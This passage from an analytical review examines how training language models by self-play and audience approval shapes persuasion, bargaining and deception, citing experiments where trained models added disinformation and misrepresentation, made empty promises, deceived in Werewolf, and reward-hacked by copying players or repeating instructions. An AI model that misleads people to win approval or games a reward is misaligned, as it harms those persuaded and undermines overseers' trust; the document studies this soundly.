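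A model wrote two competing versions for each source. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 personas, who commented on both versions and chose one. The example personas include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the version that most personas chose, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. This is much like the self-reinforcement step in Sotopia-π. The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the personas' comments. It minimises

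$$-\log \pi(m^*\mid s)\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{20}\log \pi(t_i\mid s,m_1,m_2)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a text, $s$ is the source, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two versions, $m^*$ is the winning one together with its reasoning, and $t_i$ is the comment of persona $i$.

El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new sources per task. The personas chose between the trained model's text and the untrained model's, and GPT-4o checked each text for several kinds of harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. A gain of 5.93 means the personas chose the trained model's text 55.93% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. The last two columns show the percentage of texts with each problem before and after training.

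| Task | Model | Gain | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.52 | Misrepresentation 0.91 → 1.27 | – |
| Sales | Llama | +5.93 | Misrepresentation 2.28 → 2.60 | – |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.04 | Disinformation 5.70 → 7.23 | Populism 26.69 → 29.87 |
| Elections | Llama | +4.87 | Disinformation 5.08 → 6.41 | Populism 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.51 | Disinformation 1.66 → 4.79 | Unsafe encouragement 1.60 → 1.86 |
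| Social media | Llama | +2.43 | Disinformation 7.78 → 5.53 | Unsafe encouragement 0.98 → 1.37 |

Harmful behaviour rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, and it also rose in nine of ten with rejection fine-tuning. The exception was Llama on social media, where the model's disinformation fell by more than a quarter although its posts became more popular.

The results look tidier in El and Zou's abstract because it combines figures from different rows of the table. It pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share, from Llama trained with text feedback, with rises in disinformation and populism from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning. For sales, it pairs Llama's gain from rejection fine-tuning with the rise in misrepresentation from text feedback. The social media figures come from the same row.

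Most of these problems were rare, so a large relative increase can mean only a few more texts. The largest relative rise in misrepresentation, 57%, came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. Its rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, or from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about fifteen, while its sales rose by only 0.08 points. Perhaps fine-tuning a model on its own writing makes it somewhat more error-prone, however the texts are chosen. A control model trained on randomly chosen pitches would show whether the competition was responsible.

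The measures are also narrower than their names suggest. To detect disinformation, GPT-4o checked for numbers or quantitative claims that were missing from the source, so the measure includes harmless invented figures but misses false statements without numbers. In one case, a post put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article gave it as at least 78. The populism measure is based on charged phrases, which can be sincere. The misrepresentation measure is closer to ordinary deception. One pitch described a watch case as soft silicone although the product description didn't specify the material.

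Even where sales rose, deception can't explain much of the increase. GPT-4o flagged 2.60% of the trained Llama's pitches for misrepresentation. Half of these would have won their comparisons anyway, so even if all of them had won, they would have added only 1.3 points to the win rate, which rose by 5.93 points. Most of the gain must have come from honest pitches, unless GPT-4o missed many misrepresentations. In a check by human annotators, it missed two of ten.

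Text feedback is also relevant to the view that training teaches understanding, since a model that learns to predict what each persona will think is learning something about its audience. On average, this method brought slightly larger gains than rejection fine-tuning in all three tasks, but it didn't make the models reliably more honest. Qwen's rate of social media disinformation was 4.79% with text feedback and 3.97% without it, so it seems a model can know its audience better and still mislead it more often.

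El and Zou then asked people to choose between sales pitches Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback. The 38 participants who passed the attention checks made 925 choices between pairs of pitches for 49 products. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of them, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated figure. The statistical test treats the choices as independent, though each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value of about 0.0002 suggests. It is still some of the better evidence in this literature that persuasive skill learned from simulated partners can work on people. The experiment was too small to show whether people fell for misrepresentations, because at a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have contained one.

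The results also depended on the type of audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiments with personas defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the models again became more popular. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%. This fits the argument from the formula better than it fits the idea that competition always erodes honesty. Training a model to please an audience will lead it to invent figures if that audience likes them, but does little to encourage this otherwise.

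### Training persuaders against a model listener

El and Zou's models wrote single messages and learned by imitating the winners. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning and also tested their persuader in longer exchanges. They based the task on Bayesian persuasion, a branch of game theory that studies how much one person can influence another just by choosing what information to reveal.

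A car dealer shows how this works. Suppose 30% of his cars are good, and the buyer will buy if she thinks a car is at least 50% likely to be good. Without further information she never buys. If the dealer reveals the condition of every car, she buys 30% of the time. But he can do better with a lenient inspection that passes every good car and three in seven of the bad ones. The share of cars that pass is

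$$0.3+0.7\times\tfrac{3}{7}=0.6$$

Half of the cars that pass are good, so the buyer buys every one that passes, and sales double from 30% to 60%. She isn't deceived, because in this theory she knows exactly how lenient the inspection is. Her beliefs are also correct on average, since $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0=0.3$. But if a good car is worth £1,000 more than its price and a bad one £1,000 less, she gains nothing on average from the lenient inspection, whereas full disclosure would gain her £300 per visit. Persuasion can therefore benefit only the persuader even when it involves no lies.

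Cheng and You applied this idea to debates about controversial claims. A persuader, Llama with 3 billion parameters, tried to raise another model's support for a claim on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The listener, Llama with 8 billion parameters, didn't learn during the training. The reward was

$$r = v(a)-\hat v(\mu_0)$$

where $v(a)$ is the score of the listener's final stance and $\hat v(\mu_0)$ is the score expected from its belief beforehand. If a listener moves from 3 to 5, the persuader earns 2. Cheng and You specify that $v$ doesn't depend on the true state of the world, so the reward meets the condition in the argument exactly.

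The table shows the average shift in stance over three rounds of conversation, before and after training with PPO. Only the first listener took part in the training.

| Listener | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The persuader improved with all three listeners, so what it learned was not specific to one of them. But the choice of listener affected the results much more than the training did. The untrained persuader shifted Mistral six times as far as it shifted Llama. With a single message instead of three rounds, training against the Llama listener added only 0.04 points. Larger models without this training did better. GPT-4o moved the same Llama listener by 0.62 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 1.27.

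When a language model classified the messages by persuasion strategy, the most common categories were evidence, credibility and impact. Cheng and You conclude that the models that wrote the messages rely mainly on information. This is plausible, but a message can look like evidence and still be false, and if the reward doesn't depend on the state of the world, the persuader has no reason to check whether its claims are true.

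Small models can also learn persuasion by imitation. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced the known inspection with a statement by the persuader about its own honesty. A car seller might say that if the car is bad, the buyer should assume an 80% chance that he is lying. The method sets this percentage to maximize the chance of acceptance, and nothing forces the persuader to abide by it.

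A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters learned from about 1,700 successful attempts at persuasion by DeepSeek-V3.1. In the version with explicit calculations, where the prompt supplied the probabilities and the listener's interests, its success rate at persuading model listeners rose from 51% to 95%, close to DeepSeek's 98%. When the model had to work these out, imitation raised its success rate only from 76% to 78%. It apparently learned to present an argument convincingly without learning much about what the listener wanted.

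### Experiments with people

Two large studies measured how much conversations with language models change people's minds. Neither tested self-play or models that learned to persuade in a simulated society. They show what happens when researchers select for influence over people, and which kinds of influence work.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Part of the study comes close to the training that the argument describes. The researchers used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent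 the one with the highest predicted effect.

This procedure left the persuader's weights unchanged, but it selected for the same thing reinforcement learning would. With open Llama models, it increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. It raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to about 9, at least as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points with commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike.

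Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the Llama models to imitate around 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This instead raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points, with no significant gain in persuasion. Selecting for an effect on people and copying successful conversations can evidently lead to different behaviour, even when both draw on the same experiment.

Accuracy tended to fall as models made more factual claims, and the most persuasive models made more of them. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points. When told to argue with facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

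The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of false claims also didn't predict persuasion after they controlled for the total number of claims. Similarly, misrepresentation in the sales pitches was too rare to explain the gain.

Tailoring a message to the individual helped little. Giving the models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, or training them with this information and details such as age and party, increased the effect by 0.4 points on average. Prompts based on moral reframing or deep canvassing, a method in which canvassers listen and exchange personal stories, did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. In these conversations, a model could change opinions without much insight into the other person,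 so persuasive skill may grow without the social understanding that proponents of the first view expect.

The second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared current models with expert human persuaders. It analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The experts included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, but the models were still more persuasive.

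The researchers then tried to close the gap in two ways. They let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Separately, they limited the AI to messages of human length and made it wait about as long as a debater takes to reply. The last column shows how many points each fell short of the unrestricted AI on the 100-point scale.

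| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

With the restrictions, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across the different groups of humans and AI models, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The researchers don't know why making more claims is persuasive. People may add up the arguments, come across one that suits them, or take a long list as a sign of a good case.

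In a further experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Claude increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence, compared with an unrelated conversation. Claude's advantage therefore extended to behaviour, though the sums were small.

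Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on a new decision about donating. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, and people may not otherwise sit through 15 minutes of political argument.

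These results make it credible that a language model can be very persuasive, but they are less informative about what social self-play adds. The models in the 2026 study had no special training in persuasion and succeeded largely by producing facts very quickly. Sotopia's scenes mostly reward other skills, such as making a suitable offer or handling a friend's annoyance. An agent could become much better at winning concessions in such scenes without becoming better at changing a voter's mind, or the reverse.

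### Accurate persuasion and better listeners

Critics of this view can accept that training strengthens influence but deny that this is bad. Persuasion often works by telling people something true that they didn't know. In the 2025 study, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. In the 2026 study, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, but others were far less accurate. Since false claims added no persuasive power of their own, a developer could in principle remove them while losing little persuasive power.

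This is a good reply to the view that influence requires deception, but it doesn't show that training alone will produce honest influence. If a true claim and a false one work equally well, the reward doesn't favour the true one, and the false one is often easier to produce. The reward therefore has to include accuracy. El and Zou suggest checking for harmful behaviour during training, but they point out that no set of checks can cover every form it might take. OpenAI's safeguards were also uneven in their experiment, since its fine-tuning service rejected their election data but let them train a model on sales pitches and social media posts.

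Another reply is that training can improve the listener too. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) covers both a model's ability to keep a right answer when its partner argues for a wrong one and its ability to give up a wrong answer when its partner is right. Training only for resistance made models hard to mislead but destroyed their ability to accept good corrections. Training only for acceptance generally had the opposite effect.

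On a test with equal numbers of good and bad attempts at persuasion, a model that never changes its mind scores 50%, because it gets every bad attempt right and every good one wrong. A model that always gives in also scores 50%, so a model has to tell good attempts from bad ones to do better. Models trained on a balance of good and bad attempts had the best overall accuracy, and training data from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters improved a model with 70 billion.

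The balanced training also helped when two models discussed a question as a team. Without it, when a strong Llama model was paired with a weaker one, the result depended on which spoke first. Training for resistance or acceptance alone didn't solve this and made the team less accurate. Balanced training gave good results in either order.

This shows that training in dialogue can reward a model for ending up with the right answer rather than for prevailing. That requires questions with known answers, which the sale of a car or a quarrel between friends rarely provides. Because the method trains the listener, it makes a persuader more honest only indirectly, by making false claims less likely to succeed.

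In the earlier formula, better listeners raise $q$, the probability of discovery, but with human listeners $q$ may be very low. In the 2026 study, participants said after each conversation whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers barely correlated with the share of claims that were inaccurate (0.05). A model trained on such people's reactions would hardly ever lose reward for a false claim.

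## Whether the payoff structure decides what self-play teaches

Training experiments usually differ in their models, scenes and partners as well as their reward rules, so it is hard to see how much the reward rule matters by itself. A simple bargaining game shows what difference it could make. Two players, A and B, must divide a book, two hats and three balls. Each knows only what the objects are worth to itself, and both score zero if they can't agree.

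| | Book | Each hat | Each ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value to A** | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| **Value to B** | 1 | 0 | 3 |

These are some of the possible outcomes, with B getting whatever A leaves:

| A takes | A's score | B's score | Joint score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book and hats | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Book, hats and one ball | 10 | 6 | 16 | 4 |
| Everything | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Hats only | 6 | 10 | 16 | −4 |
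| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A's reward is its own score, the first three outcomes are equally good for it. If the reward is the joint score, A should leave all the balls to B, and if the reward is A's lead, it should take everything. One formula covers all three rules. With $X$ for A's own score and $Y$ for B's, A's reward is

$$R = X+\lambda Y$$

where $\lambda$ is 0 for own score, 1 for joint score and −1 for the lead. Taking a ball changes A's reward by $-3\lambda$, so even a tiny positive weight makes A leave it and a tiny negative weight makes A take it. The book is a harder case because both players want it. B gains $1-4\lambda$ by keeping it from A, so B should give it up only if the weight is above a quarter.

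B also has to agree, which can change the result under two of the rules. Under the own-score rule, A may leave the balls to B after all, because B is more likely to accept 9 points than 6. Under the lead rule, the game is zero-sum, and every division in this bargain leaves one player at least a point behind. That player would do better with no deal, so two players who knew all the values would never agree. They can reach a deal only if one of them misjudges it, so talking is useful only for causing that mistake.

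### The same game under three rules

Before anyone compared these rules, *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (Fu, Khot and colleagues, 2023) had language models bargain over a balloon, with the seller opening at $20 and the buyer at $10. After each game, a critic running on the same model as one of the players read the conversation and gave that player three suggestions, such as stressing the balloon's quality or acting surprised at an offer. The suggestions were added to the player's prompt for the next game, with no change to the model's weights, while the opponent started afresh. One round of advice raised Claude 1.3's average selling price from $15.40 to $16.98, about as much as suggestions written by the researchers did.

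Over further rounds, the stronger models got still better prices, but more of their negotiations broke down. The average price leaves out failed negotiations, so an agent that tries to maximise it will bargain harder than is in the agent's interest. Fu and colleagues suggest that later work optimise the overall gain instead.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) compared the three rules directly in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. Their game, Deal or No Deal, is the bargain above with different numbers of objects and different values each time. After talking, each player privately submits a list of the objects it claims. If the two lists together exactly match the objects available, the players receive their rewards. Otherwise, both get zero.

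Two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games, which gave 1,000 records, one for each player in each game. The researchers trained the model to imitate the records that had above-average rewards, then repeated the process for up to ten rounds. This method is close to the self-reinforcement step in Sotopia-π. The researchers also had crowdworkers play 1,175 games against the models, mostly for a bonus on each point scored.

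| Reward rule | Self-play, before → after | With people, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Own score | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Joint score | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |

The joint scores are higher because they include both players' points. The best possible averages in self-play are 7.5 for own score and 15 for joint score. With people, the joint score peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round.

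Most of the improvement came from reaching a deal more often. Before training, only 6.8% of self-play games ended in one, because the model invented objects, lost track of its own values or submitted invalid claims. Afterwards, 96% did under the own-score rule and 91% under the joint-score rule. In games with people, the rate rose from 13% to 77% under the own-score rule and from 33% to 64% under the joint-score rule. When Liao and colleagues left out the failed games, the own-score models' results with people no longer improved over the rounds of training, and the correlation between round and score fell from 0.29 to −0.04. The models had learned to follow the rules of the game but apparently little about bargaining.

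The own-score and joint-score rules taught largely the same thing, but they affected how the models talked. Under the joint-score rule, conversations became longer and the models often told each other their exact values, while under the own-score rule conversations became shorter and less varied. The payoffs explain this difference well, since a player who shares all points equally has no reason to hide anything. But the prompts also told the models which score to maximise, so the instruction may account for part of it. Liao and colleagues did not report how a model trained under one rule would play under the other.

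Play learned under the joint-score rule also carried over less well from self-play to people than play learned under the own-score rule. A division is Pareto-optimal if neither player could score more without the other scoring less. Under the joint-score rule, the trained copies reached a Pareto-optimal division in 90% of games with each other but in only 38% with people. Under the own-score rule, the figures were 46% and 49%. The cooperative models seem to have relied more on a partner who played exactly as they did, though some failures happened because people didn't read the long messages to the end.

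GPT-4 also checked the experiment's self-play conversations for messages that misstated the speaker's values, proposed impossible divisions or contradicted what the players had agreed. Such messages fell from 27% to 6% under the own-score rule and from 24% to 4% under the joint-score rule. Lewis and colleagues, who introduced the game in 2017 with much smaller models, had found that self-play increased lying. The measure counts lies and mistakes together, and the similar decline under both rules suggests that mostly the mistakes fell. Still, the result shows that a selfish reward doesn't necessarily make a model's statements less reliable, at least while the model is still learning the basics.

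A model trained to imitate 300 successful games between people scored 4.8 with human partners, about the same as the 4.9 from ten rounds of self-play. Two rounds of self-play then raised the imitation model's score to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5.

Under the lead rule, self-play failed. The models learned to reach deals with their own copies but didn't improve against GPT-4, and in early trials they failed to agree with people in roughly 95% of games. They had learned to claim the objects that the *other* player was supposed to get. Suppose A and B agree that A gets the book and hats and B gets the three balls. A then claims the balls, and B, a copy with the same habit, claims the book and hats. Their claims are compatible, so this counts as a deal, although each player receives the wrong objects. A human B would claim the balls as agreed, so both players would claim them and there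 would be no deal. Self-play can produce private conventions like this one, which makes it risky when the partner is not a copy.

Liao and colleagues blame the small number of deals under this rule. When hardly any games give the model anything to learn from, a few odd successes can determine what it learns. They even had to add zero-reward games that had ended in a deal to the training data. The payoff structure mattered here because it gave the players little reason to agree, but a model that already played competently might not have gone wrong in the same way. GPT-3.5 was a weak starting point even at the time. Untrained GPT-4 scored 4.3 in self-play under the own-score rule, more than ten times GPT-3.5's score.

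### Zero-sum games played in words

Other researchers have made zero-sum self-play work, mostly for a different purpose. SPAG, a method from 2024, trained models on a word game called Adversarial Taboo, using a few large updates on games they had already played. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) updated the model continuously as it played noughts and crosses, miniature poker and a simple trading game against itself, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss.

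Some roles are easier than others. In noughts and crosses the first player has an advantage, and if the training ignores this, it reinforces moves that won only because of who started. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average $b$ of the rewards for each role in each game, and credit a player only with the difference:

$$b \leftarrow \alpha b+(1-\alpha)R, \qquad A = R-b$$

Here $R$ is the result and $\alpha$ determines how slowly the average changes. If the first player averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, the first player gets a credit of 0.6 for winning, while the second would get 1.4. Without the separate averages, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

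Self-play on games that included poker and negotiation raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Training on poker alone brought it to 43.4%, so almost all the gain was possible without any negotiation. Training the model to imitate 25,000 expert games brought it to 39.7%. Liu and colleagues use competition to improve reasoning, and these tests don't measure whether the model became better at dealing with others.

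Self-play training tends to stall in games that depend on free conversation. *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that as the two copies of a model become alike, nearly all their games end the same way. If every game is a draw, each result equals the average for its role, which is zero, so training neither rewards nor penalizes anything the model does. In the paper's trading game, the model's win rate against a fixed Gemini model fell even though its self-play reward and the length of its games grew normally.

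Their remedy first measures how varied the results are. If $p_o$ is the share of games with outcome $o$ (win, draw or loss), the match entropy is

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln 3}\sum_o p_o\ln p_o$$

It is 1 when the three outcomes are equally common and 0 when only one occurs. The software also keeps two running averages of the reward for each role, a fast one, $b_{\text{fast}}$, and a slow one, $b_{\text{slow}}$. They differ while performance is changing and converge when it stops. Together these determine how strongly the software intervenes:

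$$w=\bigl(1-\tanh|b_{\text{fast}}-b_{\text{slow}}|\bigr)\sqrt{1-H}$$

When $w$ is high, the software compares the most common outcome mainly with the highest value the fast average has ever reached, and the rarer outcomes mainly with the lowest, instead of comparing each result with the slow average alone.

In an invented example, 98 of 100 games are draws, one is a win and one is a loss. Both averages are zero, and the fast average has previously ranged from −0.5 to +0.5. The entropy is then about 0.10 and $w$ is about 0.95.

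| Result | Ordinary credit | Credit with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Draw | 0 | −0.47 |
| Win | +1 | +1.47 |
| Loss | −1 | −0.53 |

A draw is now nearly as bad as a loss, so the model risks little by trying something new. The method's weakness is that perfect play can look like an impasse. Two flawless players of noughts and crosses always draw, so the formula would push them to play worse. This matters less in open conversation, where nobody expects perfect play.

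Wang and colleagues tested the method in three games. In Don't Say It, each player has a secret word and tries to make the other say it. In Negotiation, the players trade five resources that they value differently. In Two Dollar, they split two dollars while following secret instructions. The table shows the average win rate of a trained Qwen model with 8 billion parameters against GPT-5.1 and two small Gemini models. Draws count as games not won.

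| Training | Don't Say It | Negotiation | Two Dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 5.7% | 2.1% |
| SPAG | 41.2% | 13.3% | 19.3% |
| SPIRAL | 37.9% | 17.3% | 26.2% |
| *Breaking the Impasse* | 54.6% | 31.9% | 36.5% |

In Negotiation, the comparison if anything favors the older methods, because Wang and colleagues used the best version of each from its whole training run but only the final version of their own. The untrained model is a base model without instruction tuning, so some of the improvement over it probably comes from learning to make valid moves. No people took part in any of the games.

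When resource values changed in every game and players had 6 turns instead of 10, the win rate in Negotiation fell from 31.9% to 17.1%, though this was still the best result of any method. The model may have partly memorised which resources are usually valuable instead of learning to find out what its opponent wants. In an example that Wang and colleagues publish to illustrate effective reasoning, the opponent offers three units of wood for two of ore. The trained model correctly calculates that the wood is worth 36 to it and the ore 80, but then confuses giving with receiving and accepts, at a loss of 44.

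The reward in Negotiation turns a game with room for cooperation into a zero-sum one. Because the players value the resources differently, many trades would make both richer. But only the player who ends up ahead wins, so a trade that brings one player 20 and the other 30 hurts the first player's chance of winning. This is the same lead rule as in the bargain over books, hats and balls. Wang and colleagues describe the game as practice in finding mutually beneficial trades and building rapport. A player may need both to get an offer accepted, but the reward gives it no credit for the other player's gain.

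### One model in every role

Jiang and colleagues make the strongest claim about competition, that training on it leads models to collaborate. In their method, OMAR, a single model plays every participant. All participants speak at the same time each turn, and the software adds their remarks to the shared conversation before the next turn. This is convenient for computation but unlike most human conversation, and the Mafia experiments showed that simultaneous speech can change who wins.

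Each participant receives one reward, at the end. Ordinary PPO would treat the whole conversation as a single long string of words and pass the reward back through thousands of tokens, which makes the credit for any one of them very noisy. OMAR first assigns credit to whole turns and then divides it within each turn. Leaving out a discount for simplicity, the first step is

$$\delta_t = r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t, \qquad A_t=\delta_t+\kappa A_{t+1}$$

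where $V_t$ is the critic's estimate of the final reward at turn $t$, $r_t$ is the reward given at that turn (zero until the last), and $\kappa$ reduces the influence of later turns. After the last turn, $V$ and $A$ are zero.

Suppose a conversation has three turns, the critic's estimates are 5, 3 and 6, and the final reward is 8. With $\kappa$ at 0.9, the calculation runs backwards:

| Turn | Estimate | $\delta$ | Credit |
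|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 3 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 4.8 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 − 5 = −2 | −2 + 0.9 × 4.8 = 2.3 |

In the second step, the software treats each turn's credit as a reward that arrives at the end of that turn, and uses the critic's estimates for individual tokens to distribute it. The first turn in the example still gets positive credit, even though things got worse after it, because the conversation ended well. The two steps reduce the noise, but a poor remark can still benefit from a good ending.

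In Sotopia, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,200 conversations, using imitation learning before reinforcement learning. For the reinforcement learning, GPT-5 rated both participants on all seven dimensions of Sotopia's rubric, and each participant's combined score was its reward.

The trained model held 100 test conversations with the untrained one and did moderately better on the dimensions used as the reward. A GPT-5 model also rated five specific behaviours that the reward did not include: seeking compromise, persuading, making commitments, expressing empathy and looking for mutual benefit. The gains there were larger, particularly in seeking compromise, and the trained model also did better than the published Sotopia-RL model.

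Some of this behaviour is real bargaining. A seller who wants $2.00 a pound for apples offers a buyer who wants to pay $1.50 a price of $1.80 if she buys in bulk. Other examples are harder to interpret. Alex wants fried chicken and Sam wants to eat healthily, so Alex proposes fried chicken tonight and promises a visit to a salad bar tomorrow. The episode ends before Alex has to keep his promise, so making it helps his rating whether or not he would keep it. Training can therefore reinforce empty promises as easily as sincere ones.

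The other test was Werewolf, with Qwen3-4B in all the roles. Each member of the winning team received 1 point and the losers received nothing, but players eliminated early received only 75% of their reward. This discount creates a small conflict within each team, because a player who sacrifices himself for a victory earns 0.75 instead of 1. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% with the trained model.

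To show what the players were doing, Jiang and colleagues counted five behaviours, some of them cooperative and some deceptive:

| Behaviour | Surviving players | Eliminated players |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf conceals its identity | 59% | 35% |
| Werewolf manipulates the vote | 43% | 26% |
| Werewolf supports another werewolf | 41% | 32% |
| Villager protects a player with special powers | 32% | 14% |
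| Villager recognises a deception | 51% | 34% |

The table compares players who survived with players who were eliminated, not the trained model with the untrained one, so it can't show that training increased any of these behaviours. It's also unclear whether these behaviours caused survival, because a villager still alive late in the game has seen more votes and heard more speeches, which makes it easier to recognise a lie.

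The rise to 72% does come from comparing the two models, but it has several possible causes. Before the reinforcement learning, the model had imitated games played by human experts, and Jiang and colleagues give no separate result for that stage. In other experiments, imitation alone accounted for most of the improvement. Jiang and colleagues also give no win rate for the villagers, although the model had practised that side just as much. In He and colleagues' hidden-role games, skill at hiding worked only against the familiar opponent, and it is unclear whether the werewolves' new skill would work against a different one.

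Without safeguards, reward hacking made the training fail. Poor turns by the winning team earned credit, and the small models began to repeat the game's instructions, copy other players or mix languages. The initial imitation stage helped prevent this by giving the models a sense of the format and of plausible play. GPT-5 also checked whether each utterance was natural, showed at least some reasoning, had the right format and avoided these failures. A turn that failed the check received zero reward, even if its team won. The researchers also stopped the training when many turns failed the check or when the model's choice of words became increasingly random.

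Jiang and colleagues describe the Werewolf reward as depending only on who won, but GPT-5's assessment of each speech also decided which turns received credit. If GPT-5 judges reasonable and well-mannered speeches to be more natural, some of the behaviour attributed to competition may come from its assessments.

### Does competition elicit collaboration?

In both OMAR experiments, agents collaborated where the reward favored it. Sotopia's scenes usually give the participants conflicting goals, but the judge can give partial credit for a compromise and also rates the relationship. If the seven ratings are simply added, the private goal accounts for only 10 of the 40 points an agent can earn. In Werewolf, players collaborate only within their team and learn to deceive the other team. Neither experiment shows a model helping an opponent when the payoffs discourage it.

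A defender can reasonably reply that nobody told the models to compromise, and that they found out for themselves when it was worthwhile. That is a claim about skill at recognising common interests, which is useful to anyone who wants agents that can settle a dispute. But it also supports the idea that payoffs decide what self-play teaches, since if a model compromises because compromise is rewarded, a different reward should teach it something else.

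Payoffs don't fully determine what self-play teaches. In the dilemmas of Piche and colleagues, ordinary self-play produced greed, while Advantage Alignment usually produced reciprocity with the same payoffs. How misleading El and Zou's models became depended on the audience, even though they competed for its approval in the same way. In Deal or No Deal, two quite different reward rules mainly taught the models to finish the game. The reward rule probably matters more once a model is competent enough to choose according to the payoffs.

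An experiment could test this by training several copies of one competent model on the same bargains, starting from the same stage of imitation and varying only the weight $\lambda$. The reward should come from the rules of the game, so that no judge can favour pleasant conversation. A weight of −0.5 would be better than −1, which would again leave the players no reason to agree. At −0.5, if A takes the book and hats, A's reward is $10-0.5\times9=5.5$ and B's is $9-0.5\times10=4$, so both prefer the deal to none. A would still gain 1.5 by taking one of B's balls, so training would reward spite.

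After training, all the copies would play a new game with the same neutral prompt, against partners they had never met, including people. In some rounds the partner would be unable to refuse, so generosity couldn't help secure a deal. The researchers could then check whether a model takes balls that are useless to it but valuable to its partner. They could use the book to test whether, in B's position, it gives up 1 point so that the other player gains 4. If copies trained with different weights made the same choices, they would have learned little from the payoffs beyond how to play the original game. If their choices differed, the training would have left a disposition that outlasts the reward. The researchers would also need a copy trained only by imitation, and several training runs for each weight, since runs with identical settings can end differently, as they did with Advantage Alignment.

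## Whether simulated judges and partners can stand in for people

In most Sotopia experiments, one language model rates a conversation between two others. The rating is useful only if people would rate the conversation similarly and the agent would do as well with a human partner. Researchers have checked the ratings several times but have rarely had people talk to the trained models.

### How closely GPT-4 agrees with human raters

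When Zhou and colleagues introduced Sotopia, they tested GPT-4 as a judge by giving it and a group of crowdworkers the same instructions and 222 episodes, 42 of which had at least one human player. Of the 235 workers who applied, 43 passed the entry test, and each episode got ratings from two of them.

| Dimension | GPT-4 and raters, models playing | GPT-4 and raters, people playing | Agreement among raters |
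|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Secret | 0.22 | – | 0.95 |

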